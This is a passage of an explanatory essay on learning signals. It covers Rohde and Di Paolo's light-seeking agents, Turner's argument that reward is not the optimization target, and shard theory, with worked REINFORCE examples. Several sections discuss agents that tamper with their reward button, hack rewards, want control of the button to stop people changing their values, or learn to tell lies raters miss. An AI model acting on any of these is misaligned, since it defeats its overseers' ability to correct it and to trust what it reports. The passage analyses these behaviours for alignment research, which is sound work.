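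In one trial, a new light happened to appear on the agent's left, and E was high immediately, although the agent had made no progress towards it. Rohde and Di Paolo prefer to see this as "justified optimism", since the agent would soon arrive. Their reading is reasonable for this agent, but only as long as it keeps approaching lights in its usual way.

### Semantic drift

Rohde and Di Paolo next used E as a value signal. They kept the estimator fixed and let evolution change only the three connections from the sensors to the wheels. Selection over generations stood in for learning within a lifetime. They now used E as the score and no longer counted the true distance to the light.

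Light-seeking decayed quickly, after only slight changes to the connections, and by the fiftieth generation the agent was avoiding the light. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, describe its path as a large circle and explain that this behaviour maximises the estimator's output.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a light stays in place for 600 time steps. The original agent searches for 100 steps with E at 0, approaches for 200 with E averaging 0.6, and circles for 300 with E at 0.8, so its overall average is 0.6. Another agent gets the light on its left within 50 steps and then keeps it there by driving in a wide anticlockwise circle. Selection on E favours this second agent, which averages about 0.73 but never goes near the light.

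Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift. The estimator's output indicated closeness to the light only while the agent behaved in a certain way. Training on that output changed the agent's behaviour, which changed what the output indicated, and further training moved the behaviour further from light-seeking. The word "drift" could mislead, because the estimator gave a high output for the same sensor reading throughout. Only the connection between that reading and being near a light was lost.

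Another of their experiments suggests that this connection was fragile. They took agents that were already good at finding lights and evolved an estimator for them, either holding the steering fixed or letting it evolve too. The agents with fixed steering were better on average at both estimating and finding lights, though the researchers had expected the other group to do better because its steering could adapt to make estimation easier. When both parts could change, good solutions were repeatedly lost. Small changes in steering were apparently enough to spoil the estimate, which would make drift faster.

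### Signals anchored to taste and touch

Di Paolo and colleagues themselves call the decay "hardly surprising", given how this estimator works. With four possible readings and no memory, a network can estimate distance only by exploiting regularities in the agent's movement. Evolution had tested the estimates only along the paths the agent took. The experiment's one agent is enough to prove that a signal can match success closely and still be useless for training, but not to show how common such signals are.

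The result does give neuroscientists a reason not to infer that brain cells evaluate how an animal is doing just because the cells become more active when it does well. When Rohde and Di Paolo allowed the estimator neuron to connect to the rest of the network, some agents came to need it for finding lights. In those agents, the neuron helped with steering by inverting the signal from the right sensor and passing it on, not by evaluating how the agent was doing.

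A defender of value systems would point out that Darwin VII's taste works differently, because its taste sensors respond to the conductance of whatever is in the gripper, no matter how the robot changes its steering. New habits affect how often the robot tastes something good, but they don't change what counts as a good taste. Similarly, the platform sensor in Darwin X responds to reflective paper no matter which route the robot takes to reach it.

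In reinforcement learning terms, E is more like a value function than a reward, because it was accurate for only one policy. Rohde and Di Paolo then changed the policy but kept the old estimates. Darwin X also relies on learned estimates, but its platform sensor corrects them at every arrival, whereas Rohde and Di Paolo's agent had no such correction. This is the best reply to their argument, but it also shows that acquired value is the part of Edelman's robots most vulnerable to drift.

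The simulation also differs from the theory that Rohde and Di Paolo criticize. It selected whole networks by their total E, whereas Edelman's rule adjusts individual connections according to what was active around the time of the signal. A rule like Edelman's might never find the wide circle. They acknowledge that their task did not require long-term adaptation, and they planned further experiments with one that did.

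The defender's reply only partly answers the criticism, because an anchored signal keeps the same trigger even if that trigger isn't what the designers wanted. Suppose the wall of Darwin VII's pen had a metal fitting that the gripper could close on. Gripping it would register as a good taste, so the robot could learn to keep gripping it instead of collecting blocks, even though the value signal had not drifted.

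### Is an embodied value system a contradiction?

Rohde and Di Paolo argue not only that some value signals fail, but that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms (*contradictio in adjecto*). In their view, the meaning of an embodied structure's activity depends on how the agent senses and moves. A value system changes how the agent moves, so it undermines the meaning of its own activity. Designers can prevent this only by separating the value system from the rest of the agent and fixing its meaning in advance, but then it is no longer embodied.

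Darwin VII's taste sense is a difficult case for this argument. It is part of the robot's body and works only when the robot has gripped something, but what it indicates does not depend on any particular behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo could reply that this makes it disembodied by their definition. The contradiction then follows from the definition, and a roboticist who wants a reliable taste signal has no reason to mind if it is called disembodied. Rohde and Di Paolo also concede that experimenters can build robots rigidly enough to fix what a signal means.

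Di Paolo and colleagues' remaining objection is about living things, whose bodies change constantly. They defend the enactive approach, which holds that meaning arises from an organism's whole activity of maintaining itself and cannot be located in one component. They describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until stopping would be fatal. The drug has become good for the patient, though no evolved module assigned it that value. They also argue that a mutation could not create the value "poison is good", since the poison would still kill the mutant.

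Both examples concern what benefits an organism, whereas a value system in Edelman's sense determines what an organism learns to do. A mutation could make an animal's value system respond to poison as if it were food, and the animal would learn to eat poison and die. Di Paolo and colleagues themselves mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharin as it would towards sugar. The drug example still shows that a fixed signal can become outdated when the body changes, and a biological theory of value systems needs to explain how animals cope with that.

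Their alternative is another simulated light-seeker, which Di Paolo published in 2000. Its neurons adjust their connections to keep their own activity within a target range, and evolution selected networks that did this and also found lights. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change that had never occurred during evolution. The agent at first moved away from lights, but over time it went back to approaching them.

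The recovery is impressive because the rule for changing connections doesn't involve light. But the target range is also a built-in standard, and artificial evolution tied it to light-seeking, so Rutkowska's complaint about passing the buck applies here too. The recovery also doesn't settle whether the agent had light as a goal, since its connections kept changing throughout, as Darwin VII's did when it relearned the swapped tastes.

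### Comparison with optimizing a proxy

Rohde and Di Paolo's result resembles a problem in AI training called over-optimization of a proxy reward, though they do not make the comparison. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train on a measurable proxy that usually correlates with it. Training then produces behaviour that raises the proxy without achieving what they wanted. Here E was the proxy, and the designers wanted closeness to the light. The two were correlated in the behaviour on which evolution had tuned the estimator, but not in the different behaviour that selection on E produced.

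Someone who blames the failure on an outdated proxy would update the estimator against the true distance each time the steering changes. Rohde and Di Paolo would expect trouble even then, and the deterioration they saw when steering and estimation evolved together partly supports them. But those agents still learned both tasks to some degree, because the true distance remained part of their score, whereas the agents that ended up avoiding the light were scored only on E.

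Those agents were very good at producing high values of E, but this doesn't show that they wanted E. The estimator in their network has no connection to the wheels, so if an experimenter removed it after the fiftieth generation, the agent would keep driving in the same circle.

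## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Rohde and Di Paolo's light-avoiding agents produced high values of E, but their steering did not depend on E. Alex Turner thinks that agents trained by reinforcement learning usually relate to their reward in the same way. In his Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes what an agent does without automatically becoming what the agent wants.

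Turner makes three claims in the essay, which need different evidence. The definitional claim is that an agent doesn't have reward as its goal merely because it learned from reward. The utility claim is that a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, does not express how good outcomes are relative to one another. The third claim is a prediction that trained agents will not come to pursue reward as their main goal.

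The prediction could be wrong even if the other two claims hold. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the forum LessWrong, has roughly that combination of views. Järviniemi thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in AI systems, but praises Turner for pointing out that AI systems aren't reward-seeking by definition.

To make the prediction testable, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimizer would take the reward that normally comes with eating pizza and skip the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

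In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards without learning a model that predicts what each action will lead to. The note mainly limits the prediction, since Turner thinks the utility claim holds for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. The limit is also not clear-cut, because a large network trained by a model-free method may learn to predict and plan.

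### What REINFORCE does with a reward

REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the learning rate, R is the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient, contains one number for each parameter, which measures how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as the parameter increases.

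Suppose a robot facing a block can either grip it or back away, and its policy has one parameter for each action. A softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities:

π(grip) = exp(θ_grip) / [exp(θ_grip) + exp(θ_back)]

Both parameters start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The robot happens to grip. The gradient is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the grip parameter and −0.5 for the other. With α = 1, the result depends on the reward as follows:

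| Reward | θ_grip | θ_back | New probability of gripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.881 |

The calculation uses R only as a multiplier. At the next block, the robot computes its probabilities from the two parameters, neither of which stores the reward. A reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.5 would also have produced 0.731, so nobody could work out the size of the reward by inspecting the policy. If the experimenter stopped giving rewards, R would be 0, the parameters would stop changing, and the robot would keep gripping 73.1% of the time.

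The agent in this example learned from reward, but reward isn't its goal, because an agent with only two numbers is too simple to have a goal of any kind. This settles the definitional claim but gives much weaker support to the prediction. A large network could contain a computation that estimates which action will earn the most reward and then picks that action. If the action earned reward, the same update would strengthen that computation too.

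### How this compares with the robots' learning rule

Like the simple product rule for the robots' connections, REINFORCE combines a shared signal with a separate factor for each parameter. Under both rules, the network can learn from the signal without representing it.

The separate factors differ, though. The robots' rule uses only the activity of the two units that a connection joins. REINFORCE uses a derivative, which accounts for how a parameter affects the final action through everything in between. In the example, REINFORCE lowers the parameter for backing away, an action the robot didn't take. The robots' rule would not change a connection to a silent unit.

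The updates also change in size differently as learning goes on. REINFORCE changes a policy less as the rewarded action becomes more certain. If the robot grips again and earns another 1, the gradient is only 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.823. Under the product rule, strengthening a connection tends to make the receiving unit more active and the next change larger. Darwin X limits this growth through its prediction error, which shrinks as the platform becomes expected.

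Whether an agent can observe its learning signal also matters for Turner's prediction. In Edelman's robots, the value area is part of the simulated brain, so other units could in principle respond to its activity. In REINFORCE, the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the policy doesn't observe it unless a designer makes it an input. An ordinary policy-gradient agent therefore has even less opportunity than Darwin X to learn about its learning signal, at least while it knows nothing about how it is trained.

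### A quarrel about words?

Several people had made parts of the argument before. Turner credits the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* with the observation that reward optimizes an agent, but the agent need not optimize for reward. He also quotes the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, who noted that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learning agents made plans to maximize future reward. A commenter pointed to K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes rewards as signals that guide training rather than sources of value to agents.

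Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger had both helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Van Merwijk commented that the paper already contained the basic point, and Hubinger commented that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner replied that he was still explaining it every week, sometimes to senior people. He had believed the opposite himself throughout his PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

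The definitional mistake is easy to make because "the agent maximizes reward" has a true reading. A learning algorithm such as REINFORCE pushes a policy toward higher expected reward, whatever the policy itself steers toward. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, proposes distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target. He dislikes Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target, and he predicts that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each separately.

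Ngo's terms remove much of the dispute, but probably not all of it. Turner describes a talk in which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio presented reward maximization as the result of reinforcement learning. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only the training process. Turner rejected this because he remembers the talk being about how trained policies behave outside the situations they trained on, though Bengio might describe it differently.

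The distinction between a utility and a learning signal is more than verbal, because two reward schemes can be equivalent as utilities and still train a robot differently. Suppose one experimenter gives the robot 1 for gripping and 0 for backing away, and another gives 0 and −1. As utilities, the schemes are equivalent because gripping is better by 1 in both. But if the robot's first action is to grip, the first scheme raises its probability of gripping from 0.5 to 0.731, while the second leaves it at 0.5.

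A defender of the utility reading can fairly reply that under the second scheme the robot learns from backing away instead, and that on average the two schemes change the policy by the same amount in the same direction. For a simple choice like this one, the expected update depends only on how much better one action is than the other.

Turner's best example is reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. A designer who gives a robot 0.1 for approaching a block and 1 for gripping it doesn't think that ten approaches are worth one grip. The designer adds the 0.1 for its effect on the policy. Hubinger answers that designers often write a reward function as an objective, with more reward for states they like better. Each is right about some reward functions, so the utility claim is a warning against assuming that the numbers are preferences. Van Merwijk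 doubts that the claim adds anything once everyone agrees that reward acts only by changing the policy. He seems to be correct when the aim is to predict what a trained agent will do.

### Why a trained agent might pursue something else

The prediction is the claim with practical consequences, and it rests on an argument about credit assignment. Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby, that a slice near the mouth is for biting. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the person comes to like friends and pizza. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition the person might have come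 to care mostly about reward.

Turner then replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the first word's pleasant associations. In Turner's example, a human trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the AI does this, its computations are about trash, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the AI works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it press the button more often in future, and nothing in its training has made it care about that.

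The argument therefore has these steps:

- Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
- Early in training, those computations concern the task and not reward.
- The agent comes to pursue things in the world before it understands its own training.
- Once it does understand, it judges the button by what it already pursues, and leaves it alone.

Turner weakened the inference from the first two steps within months. In the original essay, he stated that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would have no suitable computations to strengthen. But learning can also create new computations, for example by linking a prediction that pizza will be rewarding to the movements for eating it. In November 2022 Turner corrected his description of policy gradients, and in the revised text, forming such a link is one of several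 directions learning could take.

The last step needs an agent that can foresee how a reward would change it. Darwin VII could not foresee that gripping a block would alter its later preferences and refuse the block for that reason. Turner compares the agent to a person who avoids an addictive drug for fear of who they would become. Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible agent would then go and get it. But an agent can predict a reward without wanting it, just as a person can be quite sure that heroin would feel wonderful and still stay away. Cannell's objection works against agents that choose actions by their predicted reward, but not against the policies Turner had in mind.

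An agent that declined to press the button could still be unsafe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

Turner acknowledges that the main evidence against his argument comes from people. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is close to the choice that defines a reward optimizer, although he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary goal, so the word "primarily" matters in his prediction.

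### Does training select for agents that pursue reward?

Turner argues that training a policy until it earns a lot of reward does not imply that the policy seeks reward. Evolution selected animals for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on, so the same inference would predict that animals aim at it, but they do not.

The analogy with evolution shows that selection for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it, but not how often selection does produce such an agent. For nearly all of history, no animal had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour animals that aimed at it. AI training may not have this limitation.

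Turner's other reply is stronger. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object around. An agent that pursues reward, the place or red objects will earn the same score, so training selects for all three equally. In general, selecting for reward also selects for everything perfectly correlated with it, which gives reward itself no advantage.

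Lukas Finnveden objects that, in practice, correlates of reward are seldom perfect. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like most. If an agent trying to be correct earns an average reward of 0.90 and one trying to please the rater earns 0.95, selection favours the second. The same holds wherever a reward departs from the task even a little, as most rewards do.

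Byrnes answers that a small advantage in reward may not decide which agent training produces. Other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, could favour an agent that gets slightly less reward. Early experience matters too. If task and reward nearly always go together in the first examples, the agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants the task and understands its situation may then avoid cases in which one occurs without the other.

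The shrinking update in the REINFORCE example partly supports this reply. Once a policy takes the rewarded action 99% of the time, the gradient for that action is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at the start. If an agent already earns nearly all the available reward by pursuing trash, training puts little pressure on it to pursue anything else. Some pressure remains in cases where pursuing trash misses some of the reward, and a long training run can contain many such cases.

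Wei Dai describes how an agent with a different goal might come to pursue reward. In his scenario, designers give the agent its reward as an input. The agent is curious, notices that this number changes with its behaviour, and considers whether to try to increase it. At first its answer is no, but a slight change towards yes would earn more reward, so training makes that change. Pope replies that training can strengthen only what the agent tries, so if it never answers yes, there is nothing to strengthen. For REINFORCE, he is right about any single trial. But a policy that answers yes once in a thousand times will sometimes do so during training, which can then strengthen that answer, and this is enough for Dai's scenario.

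### Convergence theorems and what they assume

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge on the best possible policy for a given reward function. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. A large reward far away therefore raises the value of every state on the way to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is twenty steps away is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, at the starting point, so the agent will go to it if the only alternative is a reward of 1 in a neighbouring state.

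Turner points out that if people learned this way, they would travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough, whatever they thought of the idea beforehand. Real learners don't do this because the proofs assume that the algorithm takes every state and action into account, and an animal or robot that tried everything at least once would not survive long.

A reward has no effect on a policy-gradient agent's policy until the agent receives it, however large the reward is. Suppose pressing a button earns a reward of 100, but the starting policy presses it only once in a million actions. The agent has about a 0.1% chance of pressing it at all in its first thousand actions. Each reward for another action also slightly lowers the probability of pressing the button, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

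Oliver Sourbut comments that much of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into making agents explore enough, and that simulations let agents restart after a fatal mistake. Turner's point about dying is therefore much weaker for software that trains in a simulation than for a robot in a kitchen. Such software can try strange actions millions of times, including any available actions that interfere with its own scoring.

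Even full convergence would not determine the agent's goal. It guarantees a policy that earns as much reward as possible in the training environment. If reward and finished tasks always coincide there, an agent that pursues finished tasks satisfies the theorem. The theorem favours an agent that pursues reward only if training includes cases where the two differ.

### Researchers who want their agents to earn reward

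Turner's argument takes the learning algorithm as given, but researchers choose it. If an algorithm regularly produces agents that miss available reward, researchers will change the exploration method or the network, or switch to another algorithm. Daniel Filan, who defends the textbook statements that Turner criticizes, says that maximizing reward is the agent's job in the sense that an algorithm that failed to do it would be replaced by one that did. Drexler had likewise described developers as selecting among competing algorithms.

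This pressure matters most for the idea that an agent will protect its existing goals by avoiding certain rewards. A research team would notice an agent leaving obvious reward uncollected and would probably treat this as a fault. If the team then replaced the agent with a version that explored more, the original agent's refusal would have done little to protect its goals.

But researchers can select only on what they measure, and they don't always want a higher score. In a comment, Turner quotes a warning that a high score is not necessarily a sign of progress, from a paper on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning programs. In some games, an agent can maximize its score by getting stuck in a loop that yields small rewards. A team that sees such a loop may well change the reward to remove it. So selection by researchers favours agents that earn reward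 in ways the researchers approve of or don't notice. This weakens Turner's case for expecting agents to pass up reward, but it doesn't show what the agents are after when they collect it.

### An agent that finds the button early

If an agent presses its reward button by accident early in training, before it has any goals to protect, credit assignment will make it press again. If the two actions in the softmax example are putting trash away and pressing the button, and the button gives a reward of 10, a single press raises the probability of pressing it again from 0.5 to 0.99995. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can model the effects of pressing it.

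That advice is sensible for a robot with a physical button, but it implies that the prediction depends on how designers arrange training. When the scoring program runs on the same computer as the agent, designers have to work deliberately to keep the two apart.

But such an agent might not be pursuing reward. It might press the button out of habit, or want the button pressed for its own sake. A devaluation test like the one on rats, with the reward moved to another button, could help show whether it is pursuing reward. Under Turner's definition, only an agent that switches to the new button would be a reward optimizer.

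Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment on how exploration affects this. An agent in a grid does a simple task near its starting point, but its reward depends on a pattern of buttons elsewhere in the grid. The pattern nearly always matches success at the task. Steiner expects a simple policy-gradient agent to learn the task and ignore the buttons, provided that pressing them at random usually lowers its reward. He expects a program that explores thoroughly, such as Agent57, to discover the buttons and take control of them. Turner thought he would make the same predictions, at least in part. If the predictions are right, the exploration methods that help agents solve hard games also make them more likely to act as if they wanted reward.

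### Language models know about reward before training with it begins

In December 2025 Turner withdrew one of his arguments for the prediction. He had argued that reward can become an agent's main goal only if the agent starts seeking it early in reinforcement learning, when it doesn't yet know what reward is. He still finds this plausible for people, who come to care about friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But before reinforcement learning starts, language models learn from text that includes discussions of reward and of AIs that maximize it. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed this kind of pretraining.

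The mechanism he described now weakens his argument. A language model often writes out its reasoning before its answer. If the reasoning includes a thought about what the grader will reward, and the answer earns a reward, the update makes that thought more likely in similar situations.

The size of this effect depends on whether thinking about the grader increases reward. Suppose a model begins a tenth of its attempts by thinking about the grader and the rest by thinking about the task. If both kinds of attempt earn the same average reward, REINFORCE does not make either more common on average, although chance can still shift the balance. If thinking about the grader earns 0.95 and thinking about the task earns 0.90, training gradually shifts the model towards thinking about the grader. Finnveden's objection uses the same numbers, and it becomes considerably more serious when the model starts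 out with both kinds of thought.

A commenter on *Models don't get reward*, a LessWrong post from December 2022, had already described a related problem. A pretrained model has separate concepts of obvious lies and lies that people won't notice, so training on human feedback may simply move it from telling the obvious ones to telling the ones people miss. The commenter suggested giving models some of this training as early as possible, so that their values form before they become competent.

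Some evidence suggests that what a model has read about reward affects its later behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained models on invented documents about reward hacking, the practice of earning reward in unintended ways. The models then did more or less reward hacking depending on which set of documents they had read, and the difference often survived further training. This makes it harder to assume that a language model begins reinforcement learning with no ideas about reward, but it doesn't show that the models wanted reward, since a model can imitate behaviour it has read about without wanting reward.

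Turner gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. A model that has read that clever AIs always want reward may behave that way, and a developer could probably make a model prioritize reward just by telling it to. All these reasons bear only on the prediction. Knowing what reward is doesn't make it the model's goal by definition, and R is still only a multiplier in the update. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

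## Shard theory: how reward could produce many context-dependent values

If reward doesn't usually become an agent's goal, we need another explanation for what the agent pursues. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one in their September 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*. They argue that reinforcement leaves an agent with many values, each active mainly in situations like those in which it formed. They began with people because people are the only learning systems known to acquire human values.

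### How a baby comes to want juice

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex starts out with roughly random connections, so it has to learn nearly everything from experience. Second, it gradually builds a model of the world by predicting its own sensory input. Third, hard-wired circuits release reward in response to a few kinds of simple event, such as the taste of sugar, and the reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

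Pope and Turner think the genome can do little more than this. It can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because every baby's taste receptors are in the same place. But it can't easily specify a fear of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in an unpredictable location. Similarly, Darwin VII's designers wired in its response to conductance, but the robot learned its response to stripes.

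Suppose a baby happens to lift a juice pouch to its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the movement. At first this is something simple, such as reaching for a nearby pouch the baby can see. If the pouch is out of sight, the baby doesn't try to get it.

Meanwhile, the baby's model of the world improves. It learns that a pouch behind a cushion still exists and that there is usually juice in the kitchen. When a prediction like this helps the baby get juice, reinforcement strengthens the prediction's influence on the baby's behavior. Eventually the baby may crawl into another room for juice it cannot see, going around a chair if necessary. This is close to what Perez and Dickinson mean by goal-directed action, since the baby combines a belief about where the juice is with a desire for it.

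In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that learning mostly extends concepts the learner already has. Someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. Similarly, a baby that reaches for one kind of pouch could soon reach for cups and bottles.

### Shards and bids

A shard is an influence on decisions, learned through past reinforcement, that becomes active in certain contexts. A baby might have one shard for juice and another for the company of adults. If an interesting adult walks in while the baby is reaching for a bottle of juice, the baby may turn to the adult and then back to the bottle. Shard theory predicts this behaviour, which would be odd for an agent with a single fixed goal.

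The baby can carry out only one plan at a time, and Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as a kind of bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes plans that lead to juice more likely to win, in ways that worked before. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to go and get some, reinforcement will have strengthened the tendency to remember it in similar situations. The shard doesn't have to plan. "Bidding" is a metaphor, because the theory doesn't specify how large a bid is or how the planner combines several.

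Neuroscientists have described a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain send signals for different behaviours, such as fleeing or building a nest, and a structure called the striatum releases the behaviour with the strongest signal. This makes it more plausible that brains use bidding, but it doesn't show that reinforcement created the bidders.

Pope and Turner claim that most shards concern things in the agent's world model, though they allow that some concern sensations. The juice shard favours plans in which the baby drinks juice, and those plans need not include the sensation of sweetness or the reward. The rat experiments left open whether a rat works for the food or for the pleasure of eating it.

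### The modest theses and the bold ones

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan divided shard theory into nine theses in December 2022. He did this because the existing introductions were long and written for beginners, and he wanted a more concrete account that he could also criticize. He found some of the theses much easier to accept than others.

| Thesis | Chan's view |
|---|---|
| Agents are made up of shards | Wants more detailed models of agents, but doubts that shards are the right unit |
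| Shards mostly concern things in the world model | Agrees that capable agents have world models |
| Shards bid for plans | Agrees that reinforcement shapes an agent's internal workings |
| The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues | Agrees for some agents, but expects broad training to favour reward-seeking |
| Shards that plan will take control | Expects agents to become more coherent, but isn't sure how |
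| Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on the network's design | Accepts the first half to a degree, and is confused about the second |
| Designers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule | Possible in principle, hard in practice |
| Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem | Sympathetic, but still finds the separation useful |
| The theory describes people well | Leaves this to experts, but it doesn't fit his own experience |

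The first three are modest partly because their terms are loosely defined. Chan complains that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Without these, almost any context-dependent behaviour could count as evidence for it.

Hardly anyone in alignment disputes the modest version of the fourth thesis, that an agent need not pursue reward. The bold version is that thinking of agents as reward maximizers is usually a mistake. Chan objects that fewer things correlate with reward as training becomes broader. When a robot only collects trash in one room, many things always accompany reward. If an agent also solves mazes and writes sonnets, few things accompany reward in all three tasks.

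Turner had conceded part of this in the reward essay. He wrote that many tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while only one task would strengthen the skills specific to it. With a hundred equally common tasks, a computation about reward could receive up to a hundred times as many updates as a computation useful for only one of them.

In reply to Chan, Turner compared arguments from selection to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not about wolves. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because a wolf with one would have an enormous advantage. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations would produce a rifle. Turner is right that an argument from selection needs a mechanism. But the comparison is less convincing for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

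Steve Byrnes pointed out that programmers also select agents. They don't want agents that cheat to earn reward, so they will avoid training methods that produce them. Chan answered that the programmers must judge the agents by some second measure, so they end up selecting for the two measures together. Turner thinks selection by programmers is far weaker than training. If a team trains 12 agents and keeps the best, its choice supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information about what the team wants, while training adjusts every agent throughout its run.

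#### Planning shards

The fifth thesis explains how a collection of shards might become more like an agent with one goal. A person with a strong concern for health may walk home along a street with no sweet shop. The desire for sweets then goes unreinforced, while the concern for health continues to be reinforced.

Chan gives a toy model of this, in which an agent follows each shard with a softmax probability, as in the example of the robot that grips or backs away. If two shards start at 0, each guides half of the decisions. If the health shard rises to 3 while the other stays at 0, the other guides only about 5% of them. Chan thinks the shards might just as well merge.

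If the planning shards do come to dominate, the mature agent may look much like the single-minded maximizer that shard theory was meant to replace. Several critics have complained that the theory gives too little detail about how this happens. Turner has since explained that he got stuck before getting past the introductory material. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important to him because he hadn't confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

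#### Can designers choose the values?

Early experience can fix a learner's later behaviour. Suppose a learner always takes the option it rates highest and starts by expecting −1 from each of two corridors. It happens to enter the left one, finds a reward of 1, and never tries the right one, even if that holds a reward of 10. Chan expects better exploration and pretraining to remove most cases like this.

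The seventh thesis is much bolder, because it requires designers to predict how values will form and then work backwards to a suitable training schedule. Chan doubts it because of results from small networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. These networks represent numbers as combinations of waves. Networks with the same design and data, but different random starting connections, settled on different frequencies. The design also mattered, since a one-layer transformer used three to five main frequencies while a simpler kind of network used up to 50.

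This is only indirect evidence about values, because the frequencies are a method of calculation and all the networks were learning to add. But it weakens the assumption that similar training produces similar internal workings.

### An AI that wants diamonds

Turner applied the seventh thesis by sketching a training schedule for an AI that would care about diamonds. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected that this would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Training that is always about diamonds does little to teach the robot to think. Designers could add harder tasks, but the rewards for those tasks would also strengthen computations unrelated to diamonds.

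Turner's reply concerns a later stage, which he calls a values handshake, when the agent's shards settle on one stable set of preferences. An agent that chooses plans by whether they lead to more diamonds will reject preferences that leave diamonds out, because adopting them would lead to fewer diamonds. Soares complained that making a little diamond isn't the same as maximizing it, and Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve the maximization problem.

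The reply is reasonable, but it assumes an intelligent agent with a strong diamond shard, and Soares doubts that the training would produce one. If the shard had instead formed around a correlate of diamonds, such as glitter, the same reasoning would lead the agent to protect its interest in glitter.

### Do people fit the theory?

Studies of twins find that many values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that this contradicts shard theory. In reply to a similar objection, Turner said that mathematical ability is heritable too, although he doubts that the genome contains any mathematics. Genes could affect how fast some brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. This reconciles the theory with the twin studies, but it weakens the idea that a person's history of reward explains their values, because two children with the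 same rewards could still end up wanting different things.

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a large part learns from scratch and a smaller part steers it. Chan had contrasted this model with shard theory by saying that it has complex drives such as disgust built in. Byrnes thought the contrast was confused. In his view, the facial reaction of disgust is innate but the concept is learned. Most of the situations that set off the reaction are also learned, although the brainstem can trigger it directly from a taste or smell. He more or less agrees with shard theorists that only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions are hard-wired.

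*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with psychology and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences in the brain. These influences could make values less local than the theory suggests. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book may stop eating meat at home, in restaurants and on holiday all at once, without new reinforcement in each place.

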